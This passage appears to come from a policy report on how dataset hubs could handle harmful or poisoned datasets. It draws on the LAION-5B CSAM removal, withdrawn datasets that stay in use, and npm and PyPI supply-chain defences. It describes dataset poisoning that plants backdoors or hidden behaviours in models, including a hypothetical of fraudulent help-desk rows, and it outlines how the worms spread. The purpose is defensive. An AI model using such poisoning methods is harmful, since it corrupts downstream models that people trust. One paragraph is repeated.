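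Thiel then used the confirmed matches to find more. LAION-5B came with a mathematical description of each image, so he searched for entries whose descriptions were similar to those of the matches and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates. He also used a classifier that can recognise abuse images that are not on any list, and compared file fingerprints in the dataset with a list from a US child protection centre. The researchers did not view the material, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

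Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known instances of CSAM in LAION-5B. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gave the full count as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. Models trained earlier may have learned from images that nobody could check any more.

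This search relied on lists that child protection groups had spent years compiling. Hubs have no comparable list of datasets with hidden effects.

### Withdrawal and repair

LAION took down LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2023) called this a temporary step "in an abundance of caution", and added that European data protection law required immediate deletion of the abuse material. It also took down the derived datasets it knew of and could reach, and posted a notice urging everyone else to delete or clean their copies.

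The uploader, rather than the hub, withdrew the data. Stanford's report called on Hugging Face to provide better ways to report and remove such links, and the company replied that it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups, according to Fortune (2023).

LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because a host can't act on a problem it hasn't heard about. But 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material in their public chats as early as 2021, and the person who first approached Stanford had already failed to get any action. Someone who finds a backdoor should tell the host before the press, and set a deadline for the host to act.

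Repairing the dataset took eight months, partly because LAION had to remove the links without revealing which ones they were. Hubs keep a public history of changes, so simply deleting the links would have left a public list of them. Thiel had raised this problem in his interview and concluded that the dataset needed a much more drastic revision.

LAION obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and web addresses from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and several thousand more from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints of the LAION-5B images, which it had computed in early 2023 as a defence against data poisoning. Someone who controls a linked website can replace the original image with a poisoned one, and a stored fingerprint reveals the change. LAION found 2,236 suspect links, including Stanford's 1,008, without having to open any of them.

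To hide those links, LAION also removed entries that had both suspicious words in their captions and a score above 0.95 on its estimate of explicit content. This removed about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 for every suspect link. Anyone with an old copy can now delete whatever is missing from the new version, Re-LAION-5B, without learning which links were illegal. LAION released Re-LAION-5B on Hugging Face in August 2024, and users must state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

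LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the bound covers only material the child protection groups already knew about. In 2023, Thiel guessed that the real total might be two to five times what he had found.

### Models already trained on it

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of LAION-5B. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that people had probably built thousands of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version. He wanted hosts to stop distributing the models that lacked safeguards.

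It isn't clear how much the abuse images contributed. The Stanford report said they probably had some influence, but that a model can also produce such material by combining things it has learned separately. A hub that removes a model because of its training data will often face this kind of doubt. The doubt hardly mattered for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because people could see what the model produced.

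Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when Runway removed it. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of old models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, a researcher had asked Runway why the model was still available. Hugging Face told a reporter that it had not taken the model down, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The same article reported that the model and hundreds of its derivatives were on another site, Civitai.

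Other users have since put Runway's model back on Hugging Face. Two copies, *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, were online in July and August 2026, openly labelled as an archive copy and a mirror. Hugging Face could have found both with a simple search, but it had never banned the model, so the uploaders weren't evading any decision. A hub that wants a withdrawal to cover copies has to make and publish that decision itself, even when the original uploader has already deleted the files.

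### Fan fiction and banned models

Copyright claims usually give a hub a much easier decision. *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* recounts that in early April 2025, a user called nyuuzyou uploaded to Hugging Face 12.6 million stories copied from Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site. The affected sites acted quickly to get the material removed, according to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* on the fan wiki Fanlore. Hugging Face disabled access after receiving a notice under US copyright law. The uploader filed a counter-notice and had heard nothing a week later.

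A copyright complaint mainly has to identify the work and its owner, so Hugging Face didn't have to train a model or assess any harm. A complaint about a hidden effect will usually take longer to check. In serious cases the hub could suspend access while it repeats the training, much as LAION withdrew its data before the review.

The fan-fiction page also shows a good way to remove a dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* still has the original description, under a line that gives the reason for the removal and links to the notice, so someone who trained on the data can return and find out what happened. Kaggle showed users looking for the stroke images only a "page not found" error, with no explanation.

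The removal didn't prevent anyone from rebuilding the collection. A separate dataset on Hugging Face, *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, lists identifiers for about 13 million works and explains how to fetch the data. It contains none of the stories and is a duplicate of another user's upload. In *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, AO3's parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works, acknowledges that it can't remove stories from existing datasets and can only try to reduce future copying.

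Users were much more determined in the Civitai case. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, many of which users had made to generate sexual images. It gave uploaders a short period before deletion, and at least 50,000 models were eventually removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July, volunteers had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

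The new pages had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name found nothing. A separate website let people look up a banned model by its old name, address or file fingerprint, and sent them to the copy. 404 Media's reporter found the copies by entering details from two researchers' list of the deleted models. Hugging Face could probably have used the same list to find them. The company didn't answer the reporter's questions, and its rules didn't explicitly ban models of real people.

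A poisoned dataset could move between hubs in the same way, under an unremarkable new name, though the attacker would probably have to move it without help. Hubs could make this harder by sharing the fingerprints of datasets they have removed and the reasons for removal. Each hub should still decide for itself whether to remove a dataset, because otherwise a payment company that pressured one hub would determine what every hub can host.

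### How withdrawn datasets stay in use

Researchers measured this problem well before LAION-5B. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed two datasets whose makers withdrew them in April 2019 after criticism of how they had collected and used the data. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of faces, and DukeMTMC was a set of videos for tracking people across several cameras. Peng and colleagues looked for continued use in a 20% sample of the papers citing either dataset or something derived from it:

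| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | On two other sites | Not found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in the sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, there were about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in that year's papers. DukeMTMC was used more even though its original files were no longer available. Researchers mostly worked with derived versions, so deleting the original more thoroughly would have made little difference.

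Many of these researchers may not have known there was a problem. After the withdrawals, the MS-Celeb-1M website showed only filler text and the DukeMTMC site returned an error. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues suspect that this silence contributed to the continued use. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

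Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using it in December 2022, whereas Peng and colleagues had found 21. The two teams searched differently, which could explain part of the drop.

*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, gives a newer count for NudeNet, a collection of images for training nudity detectors that was available on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents from June 2019. The centre found abuse material in the dataset and had the identified images removed from the site. It also found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the trained classifier or model. These figures cover only use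 before the removal, but removing the images does not affect the classifier already trained on them.

Corrections also often fail to reach training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, includes about 12,200 papers that journals have retracted. The dataset doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. A legal dataset was missing 95.5% of the 2,082 official corrections to EU laws that Gracia could test. Gracia did not show that models' wrong answers come from these datasets. But if official retractions and corrections get lost this often, a hub can't expect a note on a dataset's page to reach people who use the rows elsewhere.

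### Removing a dataset with a hidden effect

Takedown is still worth using against a behaviour-shaping dataset. An automated training system that requests the data by name gets an error instead of the rows, which gives the trainer a reason to look at the dataset's page. For a popular dataset, that could protect thousands of people almost immediately.

Deleting rows can repair a dataset only if the effect comes from particular rows. Suppose an attacker has added 50 rows to the 5,000 help-desk answers, and each new row pairs a product code with a fraudulent repair service. Once the hub knows the code, it can find those rows, and the firm can publish a version without them. LAION's repair worked in this way because the harm was in particular links. The recipes that made a model approve of drink-driving may have no particular bad rows to delete. In that case, the hub can only warn users about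 the whole dataset, restrict it or remove it.

Derived datasets are harder to deal with. Researchers can find some of them by searching for identical rows. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) did this to trace questions from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, into later training datasets whose makers had included them by accident. A hub could run the same search for the 50 poisoned rows, but it would miss translations and paraphrases, and nobody could tell whether the rewritten rows still had the effect without training a model. Instead of automatically deleting derived datasets, the hub should therefore alert their owners and ask them to test the data.

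A model trained on the withdrawn data may also generate a new dataset that gives the same trait to a student model with the same starting weights, as Cloud and colleagues' experiments showed. This can happen even when the new dataset contains none of the original rows, so a search for those rows would find nothing.

A hub should keep a sealed copy of what it removes, unless the law forbids it. The uploader needs the exact files to appeal, and someone with a misbehaving model may need them to check whether the dataset is the cause. Thiel similarly wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 taken out of circulation but kept available for safe study.

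### Warning people who already have the data

LAION posted its appeal to delete old copies on its website, so the appeal reached people who visited the site or followed the news. Messaging downloaders directly would have been much better, but a hub can only do that if it knows who they are.

The hub can identify who downloaded a gated dataset. For open datasets, it could link a download to an account if the user was logged in, but an anonymous request leaves little more than a network address. Hugging Face's page for the fan-fiction dataset shows 2,244 downloads in one month, but not how many people made them. The hub's records also would not include people who got the data from a friend or another site.

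A hub can warn some past downloaders, and it could warn more by requiring an account for every download. For most datasets, that benefit wouldn't justify the loss of privacy, because a full download history could reveal what product a company is building or which risks a researcher is studying. An intruder could also steal the history. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 read some users' search records.

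It could reveal what product a company is building or which risks a researcher is studying. An intruder could also steal it, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 read some users' search records.

LAION-5B shows how serious the privacy risk of keeping a list of downloaders could be. Stanford's report concluded that anyone holding a full copy of the dataset with its images possessed illegal material, and Thiel said that nobody was quite sure what this meant legally. Such a list would have identified possible suspects, most of them researchers who had no idea what was in the data. If people expect a hub to keep these lists, some will download anonymous copies from elsewhere, and no warning will be able to reach them.

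A hub that records downloads could limit the loss of privacy by storing only the account, the dataset version and the date, using the record only for safety warnings, and deleting it after a fixed time. Keeping records for two years would have been long enough for LAION-5B, released in 2022, but far too short for NudeNet, which had been available for about six years. The hub should send the warnings itself, since an uploader who poisoned the data has no reason to. People who download without an account could leave an email address to receive them.

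The most private option is to keep the record on the user's computer. The download software could record which versions it has fetched and regularly check them against a public, machine-readable list of withdrawn versions, so the hub would not need to know who has which version.

A warning should also name the affected versions, describe the behaviour and include test questions, because a trainer who learns only that a dataset is "unsafe" can't tell whether a finished model is affected. If the data plants a backdoor, the hub has to decide whether to include the trigger. Emailing the trigger to thousands of people amounts to publishing it, but without it the recipients can't test their models for the backdoor or block the trigger in users' messages while they retrain. If the hub can reach only a few large deployers privately, it should give them the trigger a few days before telling everyone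 else, so that they have time to block it.

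## Security rules at npm and PyPI

Software developers get much of their code from package registries, sites that distribute ready-made components called packages. GitHub's npm distributes JavaScript packages, and the non-profit Python Software Foundation's PyPI distributes Python packages. Almost anyone can upload to either site, as on Hugging Face, and both have taken on security duties that a dataset hub could copy. Developers also already have public lists of bad package versions that their tools can check automatically.

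With small changes, the rules npm and PyPI use for protecting accounts, preventing changes to published versions and publishing warnings would work for datasets. Their method of identifying malicious uploads would not, because an analyst can run a package and observe the harm it does, while a dataset has an effect only through a model trained on it.

### How registries took on these duties

npm and PyPI tightened their security rules mainly because accounts were being stolen. After an "unprecedented series of account takeovers", GitHub promised better protection for npm. It later gave everyone who contributes code on GitHub.com until the end of 2023 to turn on two-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024.

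In February 2024, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA turned such measures into a common framework. Cable and Steindler (2024), in *Principles for Package Repository Security*, describe three levels above a starting point of very little security. These are some of the main requirements:

| Level | Accounts | Publishing | The registry in general | Download tools |
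|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer two-factor login | Limit an access token to particular packages | Let researchers report flaws; act against lookalike names | Let users fix the exact version they install |
| 2 | Require it for critical packages, such as the top 1% by downloads | Separate the right to publish from the right to manage users | Stop anyone replacing a published version; scan for malware; let users report packages | Warn about known flaws during installation |
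| 3 | Require it for all maintainers | Use short-lived credentials; support records of how a package was built | Publish advisories that software can read | Fix known flaws automatically where possible |

The levels are voluntary (CISA, 2024). Cable and Steindler want every registry to work towards at least level 1, but they call level 3 "more aspirational", especially for small registries.

The framework was still at version 0.1 in January 2026, and attacks have since exposed gaps in it. It doesn't mention three measures that registries have introduced: quarantine for suspect projects, a delay before users receive updates, and a second approval for new versions.

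### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, an attacker posing as npm support tricked Josh Junon, a maintainer of popular packages, and added malware to 18 of them. The 18 packages together had more than 2.5 billion downloads a week, according to Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

The next attack, about a week later, could spread by itself. GitHub learned of it on 14 September, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The worm's name, Shai-Hulud, comes from the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. It spread in four steps:

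1. The attacker used a maintainer's stolen account to publish a new version of a popular package, with a malicious script inside.
2. A developer installed that version, and npm ran the script automatically.
3. The script searched the developer's computer for passwords and access tokens and sent them to the attacker.
4. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of that developer's own packages.

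GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. According to Briefly, the worm infected more than 500 versions of 195 packages, so GitHub's figure may be a count of versions. Blocking known traces made sense because the worm copied the same code into each package.

Removing the packages didn't recover the stolen credentials. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker can keep some tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. A second wave came in November, with malware that was harder to detect and could also be destructive. The two waves compromised more than 1,000 packages and exposed an estimated 25,000 code repositories, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). To clean up properly, victims had to replace every credential the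 malware could have read.

GitHub announced stricter publishing rules soon after the first wave, but many of the changes took effect only in 2026:

- Staged publishing arrived in May. An automated system can submit a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. Maintainers can choose whether to use this.
- On 19 May, npm cancelled all tokens that could publish without two-factor login, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Some automated releases failed until maintainers replaced their tokens.
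- Since June, an important account that changes its email address or uses a recovery code can't publish for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to react.
- Version 12 of the npm tool, planned for July, no longer runs installation scripts unless the user allows them (GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains the change).

npm's slowest change is to end direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor login. It plans to do this in January 2027, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). That is 16 months after the first wave of attacks, and attackers have taken advantage of the delay.

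In August 2026, a related worm called ChainDrop infected 444 packages in under four hours, according to a same-day report, *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026). Microsoft reported that the worm checked whether each stolen npm token could bypass two-factor login. GitHub had hoped that maintainers would adopt safer publishing at their own pace. A dataset hub should instead set a deadline from the start, at least for its most popular uploads.

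### Trusted publishing and attestations

Shai-Hulud spread using tokens that developers had stored on their computers and build systems. Trusted publishing removes the need to store these tokens. *npm Trusted PublishingでOIDCを使ってトークンレスでCIからnpmパッケージを公開する* (azu, 2025) explains the process. The maintainer first tells npm which code repository and automated workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the build system issues a signed token that identifies it. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and allows the upload if they match. The token works only for that workflow and soon expires, so it is of little use to a thief.

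PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. More than 50,000 PyPI projects use trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded there in 2025, according to PyPI (2025).

The build system can also produce an attestation, a signed, machine-checkable statement of how a file was made and by whom. It links the file's fingerprint to the repository and workflow that produced it. Installation tools can verify attestations through an interface that PyPI provides, as Ingram announced on the PyPI blog. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation.

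If a package normally has an attestation, its absence from the latest version can be a useful warning that someone may have bypassed the usual release process. According to Microsoft, many ChainDrop versions had no matching change in the package's public source code. A tool could look for this kind of discrepancy.

### The TanStack attack

A 2026 registry attack on TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, succeeded even though the project had adopted trusted publishing and all its maintainers used two-factor login, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or a stored token.

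On 10 May, the attacker copied one of TanStack's repositories and proposed a seemingly harmless change to the original. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the proposal triggered an automated workflow, which ran the attacker's hidden code with too many permissions. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release system also used.

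The next day, the maintainers accepted unrelated changes. The release system loaded the planted files, and the malware used the system's short-lived credentials to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

According to CybelAngel, the bad versions were the first documented on npm to have valid attestations. The attestations were accurate, because TanStack's real release system had built the files. An attestation can prove where a file came from but not that it is safe.

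Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring missed it, and the project acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. Clean-up took much longer than detection. Grafana Labs, one of the companies affected, finished its internal investigation on 27 May and found that the intruders had reached only its GitHub environment, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

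GitHub has since restricted which workflows can change a shared cache, but attackers keep finding other methods. The ChainDrop worm began with a maintainer's compromised GitHub account. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the attackers added malicious code to the official repository and made a release that looked normal, again with valid attestations.

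In September, a worm that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026). Later that month, another worm spread on npm and PyPI at the same time. It activated only when someone ran the infected code, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*).

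Trusted publishing also had a weakness. If a package's settings named a repository that no longer existed, an attacker could sometimes claim the old name and publish as the trusted source. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). New settings now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer has successfully published with them, as Smith (2026) explains in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*.

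### Quarantine and removal times at PyPI

PyPI's administrators used to deal with malware mainly by deleting the whole project. Deletion is almost impossible to undo, so a mistake could badly hurt an innocent developer. Since August 2024 they have also been able to quarantine a project, as PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains. Installation tools can't find a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but researchers can still see its status. An administrator can later restore or delete it.

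By the end of that year, PyPI had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected it. So few reversals suggest that PyPI rarely quarantines harmless projects, although some owners may not have objected.

PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced a button on each package's page that lets logged-in users report the package. PyPI gives more weight to reports from a group of trusted researchers. In 2024, it proposed automatically quarantining a project after two reports from trusted researchers, or one from a trusted researcher and one from an ordinary user. A version of automatic quarantine was in use by spring 2026.

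PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It dealt with 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline for two attacks on established packages, LiteLLM (a tool for connecting programs to AI models) and Telnyx:

| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
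| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

People and automated systems downloaded the bad LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's software quarantined Telnyx automatically, but this took longer than the LiteLLM quarantine because the software has to wait for people to send reports. In both cases, about half the exposure came before anyone had reported a problem.

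### Fixed versions and automatic warnings

Many LiteLLM users were safe because they had kept to a particular version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. The others could rely on their chosen version staying the same, because nobody can replace a published version's files or reuse its number after deletion. A developer can record the exact version and its fingerprint in a lock file, and the installation tool will reject anything that doesn't match.

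PyPI recently closed a gap in this protection by rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old. Previously, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release.

Developers who want updates can protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. PyPI advises them to set their tools to ignore versions less than three days old, which would have avoided both bad releases in the table. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, has waited three days by default since July 2026, but still suggests security fixes immediately. Security researchers scan new packages as they appear, so the delay doesn't depend on users finding the malware first.

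People who have already installed a bad version need a warning. Once researchers confirm a problem, they or the registry publish a security advisory in a format that tools can read. The advisory names the package, the affected versions and the problem, and has a permanent identifier, such as PYSEC-2026-2 for LiteLLM. The developer's software checks the lock file against these advisories and raises an alert for any match. GitLab, for example, lists the TanStack attack in its advisory database and notes that each affected package had two malicious versions.

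Companies can also check advisories before a download reaches their machines. In October 2026, GitHub released a test version of a "package firewall" for business customers (GitHub, 2026). It sits between a company's build systems or AI coding agents and the registries. An administrator can have it check for known malware, enforce a delay, and look for packages that have lost their usual attestations.

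### Which measures would work for datasets

Most of these measures protect files and accounts, so they work regardless of what the files contain:

| Measure | Would it work for datasets? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Yes | An attacker can open a new account |
| Trusted publishing | Yes, if an automated system builds the dataset | People also upload files by hand |
| Attestations | Partly | An accurate origin says little about the effect of training |
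| Permanent versions | Yes | The first version may already be bad |
| Delay before updates | Yes, against hijacked accounts | People may take months to notice a hidden effect |
| Quarantine | Yes | Evidence is harder to obtain |
| Advisories | Yes | Many models lack a full record of their training data |
| Verdict that a file is malware | Only for malicious code | Hidden effects appear only after training |

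Two-factor login is the easiest rule to copy. If Hugging Face began with the top 1% of datasets by downloads, as the framework suggests for packages, the rule would cover about 10,000 datasets. A 72-hour hold after an account recovery would make it harder for someone who steals an account to poison a dataset that people already trust.

At level 3 of the framework, a registry automatically cancels its own tokens when a scanner reports a leak. Hugging Face could do the same for tokens like those Truffle Security found in public datasets, without waiting for the owner to read an email.

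Trusted publishing would suit the appliance firm if an automated job exported new help-desk conversations every month. If an employee cleaned the data on a laptop instead, staged publishing would work better, because a second employee would approve each new version. Neither would help if training on the firm's own answers led a model to invent warranty terms.

Trainers can already stick to one version of a dataset on Hugging Face, but the download software could do this by default and switch to a newer version only with the user's approval. Cesarano and Monperrus note that specialised tools such as DVC and lakeFS can create fixed snapshots of data for a training run to refer to.

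PyPI has another option that would suit datasets with mild side effects. A maintainer can "yank" a version so that installation tools skip it unless someone asks for that exact version. A hub could yank the recipes that made a model more tolerant of drink-driving. New users would no longer get them by default, but researchers and trainers who had accepted the risk could keep using them.

A package with a credential-stealing script is dangerous to nearly everyone who runs it, so its advisory can be short. A dataset advisory would also have to list the starting models tested and the results for each. It should have a status for unconfirmed reports, so the hub can warn people early and withdraw the warning if nobody can reproduce the effect.

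Matching an advisory to a finished model is harder, because the weights don't record which dataset versions were used in training, as a lock file does for packages. Trainers should keep a list of them for each model and give it to whoever deploys the model. Otherwise, a company may receive an advisory and not know that it applies to its chatbot.

Automatic repair doesn't carry over either, because a trainer who replaces a bad dataset still has to train the model again.

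### Why malware verdicts don't carry over

When researchers suspect a package, they can run it on an isolated computer and see whether it reads passwords or contacts an unfamiliar server. They can usually find the code responsible, so other people can confirm the finding quickly. To test a dataset, they have to train a model on it first, and a clean result is still only weak evidence that the dataset is safe.

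Malicious packages are also common enough for scanning to work well. According to GitHub, npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. GitHub's staff confirm each detection before acting, because even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

Suppose that 300 of 30,000 new packages are malicious, and that a scanner catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About half of its roughly 600 alarms would be correct. If only 100 datasets in a million were poisoned, about 1 in 100 alarms from an equally accurate scanner would be correct.

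However, a hub could investigate a specific accusation fairly quickly, since repeating the training takes only hours for a small dataset and model. It could reasonably promise to respond within a day to any report detailed enough to test, and to quarantine the dataset in the meantime if the alleged behaviour is dangerous.

A poisoned dataset would take much longer to report than a malicious package. PyPI users reported the malware in LiteLLM in 79 minutes because it acted as soon as they installed the package. Someone who downloads a poisoned dataset may train a model weeks later, release it months later, and never connect a strange answer with the data. A three-day delay would help if the owner of a hijacked account noticed an unauthorised change in that time, but it would almost never be long enough to reveal a hidden effect.

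### What the work costs

PyPI achieved its removal times with very few staff. In 2024 it had one full-time security employee and said asking volunteer administrators for more hours was "not sustainable". It still had one full-time safety employee in May 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, although people were creating 8,000 to 24,000 new projects a month. Outside researchers do much of the detection.

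Even this small operation depends on outside money. Fiedler, who holds the security role, reported that Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports the role and that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PyPI's second external audit. PyPI's account of the LiteLLM attack ends with a reminder that "security work isn't free" and an appeal for sponsors.

Compulsory two-factor login creates support work that is easy to overlook. PyPI resolved 2,221 individual account recovery requests in 2025, roughly as many as the malware reports it handled. A hub that requires two-factor login will need people to help users who lose their phones and to stop thieves from using the same process to take over accounts.

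A non-profit with one full-time security employee can deal with two thirds of malware reports within four hours, so Hugging Face can't plausibly claim that it can't afford to handle reports. It would need to spend more on each report about a hidden effect, because it would have to pay for training runs, but it would probably receive far fewer of these reports.

Smaller hubs need lighter duties. Cable and Steindler intended their levels partly as a list of improvements that registries could ask funders to pay for, and a volunteer-run dataset hub could use them the same way. It could start with two-factor login, permanent versions and a private address for security reports. Publishing advisories would take little work if a larger hub ran a shared database, and the smaller hub could ask outside researchers to do the test training.

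## Labels that record where a dataset came from

An uploader often knows things about a dataset that no scan can recover, such as which model wrote the rows and what instructions it was following. Uploaders can pass this on to trainers in a label with very little effort. But most labels on dataset hubs are voluntary and nobody checks them, so trainers need to know which parts of a label are proven and which are only the uploader's claims.

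### What each kind of record proves

| Record | What it contains | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset card | The uploader's description | This account published these statements | Whether they are true |
| Croissant metadata | Similar details in a form that software can read | No more than the card | Whether they are true |
| Hash, or fingerprint | A short code computed from a file | The file matches the one that someone fingerprinted | Who made it, and whether the original was harmful |
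| Digital signature | A code computed from the file and a secret key | The key's holder signed this exact file | Whether the data is safe, and whether a thief used the key |
| Lineage record | Parent datasets and processing steps | Someone declared them | Whether the list is correct and complete |

On Hugging Face, the dataset card is a text file called README.md. A block at the top holds details that software can read, such as the language and licence, and the rest is free text. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* recommends describing any potential biases, but uploaders can leave out the card.

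Croissant is a standard format for describing datasets, from the AI industry consortium MLCommons. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), it covers general details, the list of files, the structure of the records, and machine learning details such as which rows are for training and which are for testing. Version 1.1, from January 2026, can also record the sources of a dataset, file or single row, along with the processing steps and the people or software responsible. This source and processing information is optional. The required fields in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) cover basics such as the name, creator, licence and publication date.

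About 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons (2026), and Hugging Face and Kaggle both build it into their sites. That figure is a poor guide to how many have a lineage record, because a hub can generate a basic Croissant file from the dataset card. Any errors in the card will carry over to the file.

To sign a dataset, the publisher's software computes the file's fingerprint and combines it with a secret key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key could have produced it. Linking the key to a named company usually requires a certificate from an organisation that has checked the company's identity. A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. For example, the malware in the TanStack attack was validly attested.

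### How good the labels are

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 14,011 had a card, and 6,578 of those cards were empty. That left 7,433 datasets, or 31%, with any documentation.

Popular datasets were much better documented. The 31% of datasets with documentation received 95% of all downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five sections of the recommended template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. This test was generous, because the software only checked for the right headings with some text underneath. The section on social impact, biases and limitations, where a warning about a training effect would naturally go, made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards.

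Yang and colleagues also found that 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads. If use is still that concentrated, a hub could protect most users by making sure the few hundred most downloaded datasets have good labels. Its staff could write to the uploaders to get them.

The hub has grown about fortyfold since then, but the pattern seems to have lasted. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that more popular datasets still tended to have more complete cards, though the link was weaker than for models. Datasets that relied on crowdsourced annotation tended to have less complete cards.

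Information about training data also gets lost between the dataset and the model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 98,000 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. Only 39% included any dataset information. With the rest, a company warned about a dataset couldn't use the list to check whether its model was affected. The share with useful dataset information may be even lower than 39%, since a filled-in field can overstate the quality of the documentation, according to the study.

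Licences are a useful test of labelling because an outsider can often look up the right answer. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning. Hugging Face showed no licence for 69% of them, and GitHub showed none for 72%. A search of papers and project pages reduced the share without a licence to 31%, so many of the licences missing from the platforms were available elsewhere. The journal version of the audit is *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024).

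Some labels were misleading. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as free for commercial use, but the auditors classed 122 of them (26%) as non-commercial or academic-only. They counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is open to dispute. The usual cause seems to have been that contributors mistakenly applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

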